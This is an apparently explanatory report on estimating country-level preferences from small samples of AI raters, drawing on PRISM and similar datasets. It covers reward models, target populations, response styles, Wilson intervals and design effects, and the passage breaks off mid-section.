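# Estimating country-level preferences from small samples of raters

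## Why country preferences often rest on a few dozen raters

Companies and researchers who build AI chat systems ask people, called raters, to score or compare the systems' replies, and then use those judgements in training. When a dataset has raters from many countries, researchers often compute a figure for each country, such as the share of its Mexican raters who prefer reply A to reply B, and present it as what Mexicans prefer. This figure, called a country estimate, is similar to an opinion poll result, but a national poll usually has a thousand or more respondents, while a country estimate in AI research may have forty, or nine.

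Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide how developers shape a model. If a few unusual people represent a country, their tastes can influence the systems that its other inhabitants use.

### What raters supply

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a dataset released for research on whose feedback AI systems follow. Each rater typed a message, read up to four replies from different language models, and scored each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater could not see.

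In other datasets, raters make pairwise choices, picking the better of two replies. Researchers can easily convert scores into pairwise choices, since four replies with four different scores imply six preferences. They cannot recover scores from choices, because a choice of A over B does not show how much better A was. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people. One rater's 70 may express the same satisfaction as another's 90.

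Raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, mark each reply Safe, Unsafe or Unsure, depending on whether it encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger in the legal and social setting of a particular place. They also grade the severity of a violation on a five-point scale. Country comparisons of this sort can rest on very few people. In *DiaSafety-CC*, by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, three raters from Nigeria and three from India relabelled a set of dialogues that Western raters had already labelled.

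### What a reward model does with the judgements

Developers cannot ask people about every reply a model might produce, so many train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, which is higher for replies that raters would probably like more. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM. A rater asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second reply, and that preference is one training example for the reward model.

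The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the reward for reply A minus the reward for reply B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every reply's reward would leave the probabilities unchanged.

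The developer then has the language model write replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

In its basic form, this recipe treats all raters as sharing one underlying set of preferences, as Liu and colleagues note. This matters for countries because, when raters' preferences differ, the fitted reward is a compromise that leans towards whoever supplied the most comparisons.

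### Why developers want country figures

For years, the people who supplied the most comparisons lived in very few places. Among the early feedback studies that Kirk and colleagues compared with their own, two had only American raters and one had only British raters, according to the available demographic records. The PRISM alignment project cites this as its motivation, since a narrow set of crowdworkers was steering models that hundreds of millions of people use.

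One response is to build a version of the model for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train reward models meant to reflect a single country's point of view, which a developer can use to tune a chat system for that country. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, instead turn answers from international values surveys into artificial preference pairs and train country-specific models on those. They argue that local language is not enough, because earlier work found that models built for a region can be fluent in its language and still reflect American values.

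Cultural differences also matter for safety, because raters' votes commonly decide which replies count as safe. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) estimate that roughly 10% of the items they examined would probably pass as safe if the raters did not adequately represent different cultures. They found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the geography of their raters. Researchers who want country figures therefore have few datasets to choose from, and they often use PRISM.

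### Who the PRISM raters were

PRISM has 1,500 raters, all recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they filled in a survey about themselves and then talked with 21 language models. They earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. It produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

Researchers still train on these data. Oh and colleagues use them for their country reward models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on PRISM scores, then brought back 530 of the original raters after two years to judge the models.

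PRISM's raters were born in 75 countries, but the number of raters per country varies enormously.

| Raters per country of birth | Countries | Raters in the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 292 to 338 | 2: United States (338), United Kingdom (292) | 630 |
| 47 to 91 | 7: South Africa (91), Mexico (69), Australia (65), New Zealand (64), Chile (63), Canada (50), Israel (47) | 449 |
| 10 to 19 | 19, including Nigeria and Spain (19 each), Germany (17) and France (14) | 284 |
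| 2 to 9 | 23, including India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) and China (4) | 111 |
| 1 | 23, including Brazil, Colombia, Kenya and Malaysia | 23 |

(These bands add up to 74 birthplaces and 1,497 people. Three people preferred not to give a country of birth, and the published total of 75 probably counts them as a category.)

Nine countries supply 72% of the raters, while 46 countries have fewer than ten each. These counts are slightly too high, because 104 of the 1,500 people completed the survey but never rated a conversation.

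Oh and colleagues chose the seven countries in the table's second band. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they saw as representing majority opinion, and several other countries where too few people had taken part. Agarwal and colleagues wanted models for India, Japan, Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They found nine PRISM raters each for India and Japan, one each for Brazil and Malaysia, and none for Zimbabwe, so they decided not to train on PRISM.

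### Why the counts are so uneven

Few people were available in the thinly covered countries of Asia and most of Africa, but in much of Europe the small numbers were deliberate.

Kirk and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers whose Prolific records showed that they lived in the country of their birth. They set the second condition to keep expatriates from filling the sample. Of the 100,585 workers who met both conditions, about 70% were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa.

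| Recruitment study | Fluent in English | Also living in country of birth | Recruited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 38,114 | 36,205 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 37,408 | 33,678 | 341 |
| South Africa | 7,061 | 6,584 | 88 |
| Portugal | 3,649 | 3,284 | 7 |
| Poland | 2,975 | 2,850 | 14 |
| New Zealand | 511 | 389 | 77 |
| Chile | 455 | 416 | 65 |
| Asia (one joint study) | 196 | 32 | 18 |

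In the Asian row, the birthplace rule cut the pool from 196 workers to 32, and the team recruited eighteen of those 32. In the survey, eleven of the eighteen gave Japan as their country of residence and seven gave South Korea. No rater reported living in India. The nine raters whom PRISM users count as Indian were born there but said they lived elsewhere, and the nineteen Nigerians were likewise born in Nigeria but living elsewhere. Both groups were included because the team kept raters whose survey answers did not match Prolific's records.

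Portugal is the opposite case, with 3,284 eligible workers but only seven raters. The team wanted the regions of the world to have similar weight, so it set a quota for each country, capped at 100 open places outside the United States and the United Kingdom. The 23 European countries other than the United Kingdom shared 270 raters, about twelve each. Latin America's raters all came from Mexico and Chile, which is why Chile has far more raters than Germany. This distribution makes sense for a dataset meant to be broad, but it leaves very little data for studying preferences in Portugal.

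The United States and the United Kingdom received larger samples because they were the only countries for which Prolific could supply a sample matched to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, and it required at least 300 people for that service. (The match was imperfect, and the team later trimmed both samples to improve it.)

Cost also limits sample size. Raters were paid about £9.90 each, or £14,850 in total, and nearly half of that went to the two large samples. At the same rate, 300 raters in each of 75 countries would cost roughly £223,000. Forty in each would cost about £30,000, which many research groups could afford, but a larger budget would not have been enough to recruit forty per country in Asia, because the pool had only 32 eligible workers for the whole continent.

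The shortage of raters has continued since PRISM. In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues dropped Malaysia and Zimbabwe from the human evaluation of their models because Prolific still had too few participants there. For India, Brazil and Japan, they had between 31 and 40 people per country in each comparison. The values surveys they used to build their training data typically have trained interviewers question at least 1,200 people per country face to face, which few AI projects are equipped to do.

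### Sampling error and bias

Suppose a dataset covers 30 countries with 40 raters each, and is used to estimate the share of each country's people who prefer reply A to reply B. In one country, the true share is 60%. A random sample of 40 people should contain about 24 who prefer A, but it could easily contain 21 or 28 by chance, and the estimate would then be 53% or 70%. Sampling error is the gap between the estimate and the truth that arises because only some people were asked. With 40 raters, there is about a 7% chance that fewer than half will prefer A, so that the estimate wrongly shows a majority preferring B. With nine raters, the chance is 27%.

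Researchers have only one sample and don't know the true figure, so they usually report a range around their estimate. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true figure 95% of the time over many repeated samples. If 24 of 40 raters prefer A, a standard method gives a range from 45% to 74%. If six of nine do, it gives 35% to 88%, which is compatible with a country that clearly leans towards B or one that prefers A almost unanimously.

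Bias is error in a consistent direction, caused by who ends up in the sample or how the researcher asks the question. Suppose that 70% of men and 50% of women in the invented country prefer A, and that the population is half male. The true share is 60%. A sample in which 69% of raters are men will give about 64% on average, however many raters it includes. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters in the full sample of Community Alignment, a much larger preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), before its makers drew a balanced subset.

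PRISM's raters differ from other people in their countries in ways that are harder to correct. They were fluent in English, had joined a site for paid studies, had access to a laptop or desktop computer (the task did not work on phones), and chose to spend an hour talking to chatbots. A confidence interval doesn't account for these differences, because it measures only sampling error and is calculated as if the raters were drawn at random from the people they are meant to describe.

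### Nine raters in a large dataset

A dataset of 1,500 people, such as PRISM, can still give unreliable estimates for individual countries, because the precision of each estimate depends on the number of raters from that country. For a simple random sample, the variance of an estimated share is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n is the number of raters behind that estimate. For India in PRISM, n is nine.

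Suppose a team expanded PRISM to 15,000 raters and recruited all the new ones in the United States and the United Kingdom because the workers are there. The margin of error for the whole pool would shrink from about 2.5 percentage points either way to less than one, but the estimate for India would still range from 35% to 88%. Adding raters would narrow that range only if some of them were Indian, or if the analyst assumed that Indians resemble people elsewhere closely enough for other countries' answers to count as evidence about them.

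Extra ratings from the same people do not solve the problem either, though they can make the sample look larger. PRISM's active raters scored about 49 replies each, so nine raters from India would contribute about 440 scores. Those scores would show fairly well what the nine people like, but they would still come from only nine raters.

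## Deciding what the country figure should describe

The nine Indian raters in PRISM were born in India but lived elsewhere. Whether their answers are evidence about India depends on what the analyst means by Indian preferences. The analyst must define that before calculating anything, and must also decide which replies people should judge, how to weight a rater who gave ten judgements against one who gave a hundred, and whether a score of 80 means the same thing in two countries. These choices can change a country estimate as much as sampling error does, and recruiting more raters does not reduce their effect.

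### Which people the figure covers

The target population is the group of people a figure describes. Suppose a country's adults fall into three groups with different tastes.

| Group | Share of adults | Share of group preferring reply A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online and fluent in English | 10% | 75% |
| Online, not fluent in English | 50% | 55% |
| Not online | 40% | 35% |

Option A is preferred by 49% of all adults, 58% of internet users, and 75% of English speakers who are online. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. A team that recruits only online English speakers and calls the result "what the country prefers" will overstate the preference for A among all adults by 26 points.

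The right population depends on how the figure will be used. A company adjusting a chat system for its customers needs to sample people who use it or soon will. A regulator deciding which replies count as harmful has reason to include people who never open a chatbot, because other people's use of one can still affect them. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to age in *D3CODE*. They collected ratings of offensive language from 4,309 people in 21 countries and required at least 15% of the raters in each region to be 50 or older, since older people do less crowdsourced work but technology affects them just as much. But they accepted only people who reported a high level of English, because the comments were in English.

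English-only samples may also make countries look more alike than they are. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier research in which answers varied less between countries when people filled in a questionnaire in English than in their own language. People may adapt their answers to the culture they associate with English, or they may choose the middle of the scale because they lack the confidence to give a decisive answer in a foreign language.

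Paid raters can also have motives that ordinary users lack. In PRISM, the model a rater scored highest in the first turn stayed for the rest of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have chosen a "bad" model because they found an offensive or controversial one more interesting to talk to.

Adjusting a crowdworker sample's mix of ages or ethnic groups produces an estimate for all adults only if people outside the recruitment pool have similar preferences to people of the same age or ethnic group inside it. Labeling the figure narrowly is often more honest. PRISM's Chilean estimate, for example, describes English-speaking Prolific workers from Chile, and labeling it that way lets readers judge how far to extend it.

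### Who belongs to a country

A dataset may record a rater's country of birth, current residence, longest residence or nationality. For most people these are all the same. In PRISM, 179 raters (12%) gave different countries of birth and residence, and these raters are concentrated in certain countries. For example, 47 raters were born in Israel but 61 lived there, so at least 14 of the residents were born abroad. If all 47 still lived in Israel, and half of them preferred reply A while 80% of the 14 immigrants did, Israel's figure would be 50% by birth and 57% by residence.

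In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of longest residence or country of birth to country of current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have had time to absorb local values. They also prefer country of birth to nationality, because people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns the best pay on a crowdwork site.

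To test this order, they assigned raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries whose people give similar answers in international values surveys. They then used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to check which definition of membership best predicted the raters' safety judgements. The AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is the probability it gives to the observed data. Lower values are better, and the first term penalises complexity.

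| Dataset | No cultural zone | Birth | Current residence | Longest residence | Nationality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 59,505.8 | 59,498.5 | 59,501.6 | – | – |
| DIVE (safety of generated images) | 84,658.1 | 84,650.6 | – | – | 84,665.1 |
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | 5,273.4 | – | 5,278.5 | 5,277.7 | – |

The evidence for this order is uneven. In DIVE, country of birth clearly predicts better than nationality, which does worse than using no cultural information. But DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result mainly concerns immigrants in those two countries. In PRISM, country of birth beats country of residence by only 3.1 points, which is unsurprising because the two definitions agree for 88% of raters. NLPositionality offers no real support for preferring longest residence, because both definitions did worse than leaving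 culture out and 97% of its raters came from a single zone. That preference rests on the argument about immigrants rather than on data.

The test also favours whichever definition separates the groups best, which suits a researcher studying how upbringing shapes people's judgements. But a developer who wants to serve the people now living in Israel should count all 61 residents in the sample, including those who arrived last year. Davani and colleagues grouped raters by residence. PRISM asked for people born and living in the same country. This mostly avoids the problem by leaving migrants out, but it changes the target population. In a country where a quarter of adults were born abroad, a sample recruited under that rule would describe only the other three quarters.

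### Whether countries judge the same things

In a crossed design, raters from every country judge the same items, while in a nested design each country's raters judge a separate set. D3CODE is crossed by region. Each of its 4,554 social media comments has labels from at least three raters in each of eight world regions. Each region contains two to four countries, so a comment may have no rater from a particular country. CulturalFrames, a dataset of ratings of generated images, is nested by culture. Saakyan and colleagues had to exclude it from their search for individual items on which cultures disagreed, because no two cultures had rated the same image.

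In PRISM, each rater wrote their own prompts and scored the replies. A gap between two countries' scores could therefore come from the raters' preferences or from the topics they chose.

Suppose that raters in two countries, X and Y, have identical tastes. In both countries, 80% of raters prefer model A to model B when they ask for recipes, and 30% prefer A when they ask about politics. The countries differ only in how often their raters ask about each topic.

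| | Recipe questions | Political questions | Share preferring A overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country X | 75% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Country Y | 25% | 75% | 42.5% |

X's overall share is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30% = 67.5%, and the same calculation for Y gives 42.5%. An analyst would conclude that X prefers model A and Y prefers model B, and having a thousand raters in each country would only make the analyst more confident. The gap disappears if the analyst compares the countries within each topic or gives both countries the same mix of topics. With half recipes and half politics, each country's share is 55%.

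This could easily happen in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised them. About 11% of these links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Raters from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The ranking of models also depended on the kind of conversation. Zephyr-7b did very well when raters brought up controversial subjects but much less well when they could talk about anything, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

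Kirk and colleagues also found regional differences in the rankings. Compared with the overall ranking, llama-7b was seven places lower among raters from Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher among those from Africa. This analysis used a subset of raters with equal numbers of free, values-based and controversial conversations. Raters still chose their own topics within each type, however, so the regional shifts could reflect differences in topic as well as taste.

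Countries can also differ because their raters saw different models. PRISM's software picked the models at random, and the average rater in the balanced subset scored 14 of the 21. If a country has nine raters, they may by chance have seen more of the popular models. Adding raters reduces this imbalance but not an imbalance in topics.

Matching on topic needs more data than most countries have. Forty raters with six conversations each would produce 240 conversations. In PRISM, 30% of prompts fitted none of the 22 topics. At that rate, 168 conversations would remain, an average of fewer than eight per topic. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts, including "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked. Raters disagreed about the replies even when the question was the same, so differences in topic do not explain all the disagreement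 between people. But clusters of this size are much too small for comparing countries.

A crossed design avoids these difficulties, but someone has to choose the items. D3CODE's comments came from existing English-language collections, so a figure based on them describes how Brazilians or Egyptians react to that material, which may be very different from what they read at home. Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment, and Davani and colleagues dropped those answers. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Chinese-influenced region and sub-Saharan Africa. The regional figures are therefore based on slightly different sets of comments. A crossed design is still much safer for comparing countries, while a nested one is better for learning how satisfied people in one country are with answers to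 their own questions.

### One vote per rater or one per rating

When raters contribute different amounts, there are two natural ways to average them. Suppose that rater i made mᵢ comparisons and preferred A in a share yᵢ of them, and that the country has n raters. The rater-level average gives each person one vote:

(y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

The rating-level average gives each comparison one vote:

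(m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

In a hypothetical country with nine raters, eight make ten comparisons each and choose A half the time, while the ninth makes 120 and chooses A 90% of the time. The rating-level average is (40 + 108) / 200 = 74%, which looks like a strong national preference. The rater-level average is (8 × 50% + 90%) / 9 = 54%. The ninth rater's extra comparisons account for the 20-point difference. With 39 ordinary raters instead of eight, the two averages would be 59% and 51%, so the same person has less effect in a larger sample.

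Contributions to real datasets can be this lopsided. Kirk and colleagues report that 28 people supplied more than 80% of the comparisons in an early feedback dataset by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

One vote per rater is the natural choice for a figure about a country's people. One vote per rating makes sense if the figure should describe a typical conversation and heavy raters are also heavy users. But in a paid study, the number of ratings mostly reflects the task and the rater's patience. The weakness of one vote per rater is that someone who made a single comparison, and so scores either 0% or 100%, counts as much as someone who made fifty. Davani and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving every rater 40 items, which makes the average over raters nearly equal to the average over ratings.

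A developer can also adopt the rating-level average without noticing, because training a reward model on preference pairs weights each pair equally by default. A PRISM rater who saw four replies to an opening prompt supplies up to six pairs, while one who saw three supplies at most three, and each later turn, with two replies, adds one. An analyst who averages by rater may therefore be describing a different quantity from the one the model learned.

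### How people in different countries use rating scales

Some people choose the ends of a scale whatever the question, others stay near the middle, and others tend to agree with any statement. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. These styles matter here because they differ between countries.

Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) illustrate the problem with a nine-point scale in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*. People in two countries can feel the same, yet one country averages 6 and the other 8 because people in the second choose high numbers more readily. Real differences can also disappear if people in the country with stronger feelings are more reluctant to choose numbers away from the middle.

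*Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues, 2009) measured these habits in large social surveys from 16 countries. On average, country accounted for 12% of the variation between people in how readily they agreed and 11% of the variation in how often they chose extremes. The share varied by subject, and for agreeing it ranged from 4% on the role of government to 23% on family life. These figures may include some real opinion, since a person may choose "strongly agree" because they hold a strong view.

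In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) got around that difficulty by having 2,965 students rate the same 30 short descriptions of imaginary people, who ranged from very careless to very conscientious. Since everyone judged the same characters, differences in the ratings could not come from real differences between the people being rated. Differences between the 22 samples accounted for 8.2% of the variation in students' tendency to choose extreme ratings, so most of the variation was between individuals within the same sample.

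That seemingly small share has a large effect on national averages. The students had also rated their own conscientiousness. When Mõttus and colleagues corrected those ratings for response style, individuals' old and new scores correlated at 0.98, but the old and new rankings of the 22 samples correlated at only 0.68. Hong Kong rose 11 places and Germany rose eight, while Malaysia fell seven. Averaging many people largely cancels out individual habits, but not a habit that the whole sample shares. The correction can go too far, however, because it also removes any real difference in conscientiousness that goes along with extreme answering.

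These results do not justify a fixed correction for each part of the world. Students in Hong Kong chose extreme answers least of all the samples, and students in Changchun, also in China, chose them most, although researchers often describe East Asians as moderate responders. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most people treat the steps of a scale as evenly spaced, or nearly so. The departures were largely differences between individuals, unrelated to social and demographic traits. That is reassuring about comparisons between demographic groups, but it concerns the spacing of the steps, not how readily people in a country choose the ends of the scale.

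Response styles have already affected published comparisons. Ulitzsch and colleagues reanalysed a 45-country study which reported that people experience love more intensely as countries develop, up to a point, and then less intensely. When they allowed for national differences in extreme answering, the standardised estimate of this curve was about half as large, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

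How moderately or extremely people answer can also distort measurements of how well an AI system matches a country's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) includes a test of an artificial model that always gives the exact midpoint of the scale. By the usual measure, this model agrees better with groups of Europeans who answer moderately than with groups who answer at the extremes, even though it has no opinions. A language model that hedges could likewise appear to share the values of a country whose people tend to answer moderately.

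### What rankings repair and what they lose

One remedy is to ignore the scores and keep only each rater's order of preference. If one rater gives replies A and B scores of 95 and 60, and another gives them 62 and 55, both rank A first. Any habit that raises, lowers, stretches or squeezes a rater's scores without changing their order then has no effect. The figure used in the 30-country illustration, the share of raters who prefer A to B, already depends only on this order.

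To test ranking, Harzing and colleagues asked MBA students to rate the importance of job features and to rank their top three solutions to some management problems. The rankings grouped countries more like earlier cultural research than the ratings did, with the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland tightly together. This supports ranking, but the two tasks asked about different things, so the format may not fully explain the result.

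Rankings omit how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose 60% of a country's raters score reply A five points above reply B, and 40% score B forty points above A. A wins the ranking by 60% to 40%, but B's average score is 13 points higher. Rankings also omit whether people are satisfied with either reply. A country whose raters score the two replies 20 and 10 has the same ranking as one whose raters score them 90 and 80, although people in the first country would probably rather have a different system.

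The treatment of ties can bring response styles back into the results. When Kirk and colleagues converted PRISM scores into wins and losses between models, they used a tie threshold of five points. A rater who keeps every score between 48 and 52 would then seem to have no preferences, even if they always put the same model first. With a smaller threshold, a small, careless movement of the slider counts as much as a strong preference.

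Some compromises keep part of the strength of feeling. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) reports an analysis in which the researchers subtracted each person's average from their 36 ratings and divided by the spread. This keeps the relative size of the gaps between a person's scores but removes their overall satisfaction. In PRISM, it would also remove a real difference in scores whenever a country's raters had received worse replies than others. A finer scale is another option. Harzing and colleagues found that differences between countries in extreme answering, as measured by a standard test statistic, were about 43% smaller on a seven-point scale than on a five-point one, although different students answered each version. PRISM's 100-position slider may help for the same reason.

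For safety ratings, a ranking is not enough, because the safer of two replies can still be dangerous. Analysts who need the scores themselves can try several plausible corrections, as Ulitzsch and colleagues advise, and check whether the national difference remains after each one. A team still collecting data could use the method of Mõttus and colleagues by having every rater in every country score the same small set of replies alongside their own conversations. Those shared replies would show how each country's raters use the scale, and would give a dataset like PRISM a small crossed subset on which to compare them.

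## Putting a margin of error on one country

After deciding whom a country figure describes and how to average the judgements, an analyst needs to calculate the figure's margin of error. The calculation is short when each rater makes one judgement, but most datasets contain many judgements from each rater. Treating these as if they came from separate people makes the reported margin much too small.

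### One judgement per rater

Suppose 40 raters in a country each compare replies A and B once, and 20 prefer A. The textbook method starts from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For a share, it is the square root of the variance p(1 − p)/n given earlier, with the sample's share p̂ in place of p. In large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which gives the interval

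p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Here the standard error is 7.9 percentage points and the margin is 15.5 points either way, so the interval runs from about 35% to 65%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it would take 160 raters.

This formula, often called the Wald interval, works badly in small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true share. When the true share is 50%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 91.9% of the time with 40 raters and 89.1% with ten. Adding raters does not steadily improve this rate. It is 95.1% with 17 raters but 90.4% with 18, because the number who prefer A must be a whole number, and one extra rater can move a fairly likely count just outside the range for which the interval contains 50%. Many textbooks allow the formula when at least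 five or ten people are expected on each side of the question. Forty raters with an expected even split easily pass that test, even though the interval contains the true share less than 95% of the time.

A better choice is the Wilson interval, which produced the ranges given earlier for 24 of 40 raters and six of nine. It includes every possible true share p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p itself rather than from the sample. Finding the two ends means solving (p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n for p, where z is 1.96. The solution is

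[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With 20 of 40 raters, it gives almost the same range as the simple formula. With nine raters, the two can differ greatly.

| Raters preferring A | Simple normal interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 9 | 23% to 88% | 27% to 81% |
| 6 of 9 | 36% to 97% | 35% to 88% |
| 8 of 9 | 68% to 109% | 57% to 98% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

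The simple formula gives an upper limit above 100% when eight of nine raters agree, and a margin of error of zero when all nine do. Unanimity is common in samples this small. If 90% of a country prefers A, all nine raters will prefer A in 39% of samples. In that case, the simple interval contains the true share in only 60% of samples, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval. If the country is evenly split, the simple interval contains the true share in 82% of samples and the Wilson interval in 96%.

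Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same pattern in simulated AI test results. Each answer is right or wrong, so the mathematics is the same as for a choice between A and B. They generated 80,000 datasets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 answers each and true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 answers, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and a Bayesian method that treats every possible share as equally likely before seeing the data both performed well at every size. If eight out of nine raters choose A, the Bayesian interval is 55.5% to 97.5%, close to Wilson's.

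Some software offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For the same nine raters, it runs from 52% to nearly 100%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval similar to it, for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they suggest adding two imaginary raters who prefer A and two who prefer B, then applying the simple formula.

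### Average scores

If each rater gives one score rather than making a choice, the usual interval is

x̄ ± t × s/√n,

where x̄ is the average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 because s is itself only an estimate from a few people. It is 2.02 for 40 raters and 2.31 for nine.

Suppose scores run from 1 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 20. The margin is 6.4 points with 40 raters and 15.4 with nine. Using 1.96 as the multiplier for nine raters would give a margin of 13.1 points, and the interval would contain the true average about 91% of the time. Such coverage figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. If most people score a reply near 90 and a few score it near 5, a sample of nine may easily include none of the low scorers, which would make the average too high and the margin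 too small.

The t interval is a poor substitute for the Wilson interval when each rater makes a single choice. Bowyer and colleagues tried the t interval on differences between two success rates. Coverage improved, but in the smallest samples the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

### Twenty judgements from the same person

A rater who likes short, direct answers will tend to choose them across conversations, so an analyst learns less about the country from that rater's twentieth choice than from a new rater's first. The size of this difference depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in judgements that comes from stable differences between raters.

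To see how this works, write rater i's judgement number j as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the country's true average, aᵢ is rater i's lasting tendency to be above or below it, and eᵢⱼ is everything that changes from one judgement to the next. Let B be the variance of aᵢ and W the variance of eᵢⱼ. One judgement has variance B + W, and the ICC is B/(B + W).

Averaging m judgements from one rater shrinks the changeable part but leaves the lasting part alone, so the rater's average has variance B + W/m. Averaging n such raters divides the whole by n, which gives (B + W/m)/n. If all nm judgements had come from different people, the variance would have been (B + W)/(nm). The ratio of the two is the design effect:

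design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would give an equally precise estimate.

With 40 raters, 20 judgements each and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 800 judgements therefore give as much precision as about 276 independent ones, and the margin of error around a share of 50% is 5.9 points. An analyst who treated all 800 as independent would report 3.5 points. That narrower interval would contain the true share about 75% of the time, or 55% if the ICC were 0.3.

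| Judgements from each of 40 raters | Margin if counted as independent | Margin, ICC 0.1 | Margin, ICC 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The first few extra judgements from each rater help a great deal, but later ones add little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by the ICC, which for 40 raters is 400 at an ICC of 0.1 and 133 at 0.3. Getting a more precise estimate than this limit allows requires more raters. At an ICC of 0.1, 80 raters making ten judgements each give a margin of error of 4.8 points, while 40 raters making 40 each give 5.4 points, despite supplying twice as many judgements.

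Even an ICC of 0.1 reflects sizeable differences between people. If a country is evenly split, raters' long-run shares for A have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so one person may choose A 35% of the time and another 65%. An ICC of 0.3 raises the standard deviation to 27 points. The ICC depends on what raters judge, and will probably be higher for a lasting taste, such as liking brief replies, than for a choice between two models whose quality varies from question to question.

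The ICC can be estimated from the data. If 40 raters with 20 judgements each were all alike, their individual shares would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. At an ICC of 0.1, the standard deviation would be 19 points. The extra spread comes from lasting differences between raters, and measuring it well takes a fair number of raters.

The margin of error is wider still when some raters contribute many more comparisons than others. In the earlier example, one of the nine raters made 120 of the 200 comparisons. With an ICC of 0.1, the average over all comparisons would be only as precise as one over 24 independent comparisons. Giving each rater equal weight raises that to about 50. Weighting the sample to match a census will usually reduce the effective sample size further.

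### What happened when researchers allowed for differences between raters

An error of this kind can produce convincing findings about groups. In the POPQUORN dataset, raters scored Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Its creators, Pei and Jurgens, reported that scores differed by raters' race, age and other characteristics. They used a regression, which estimates each characteristic's link to the scores while holding the others fixed. Their regression accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others.

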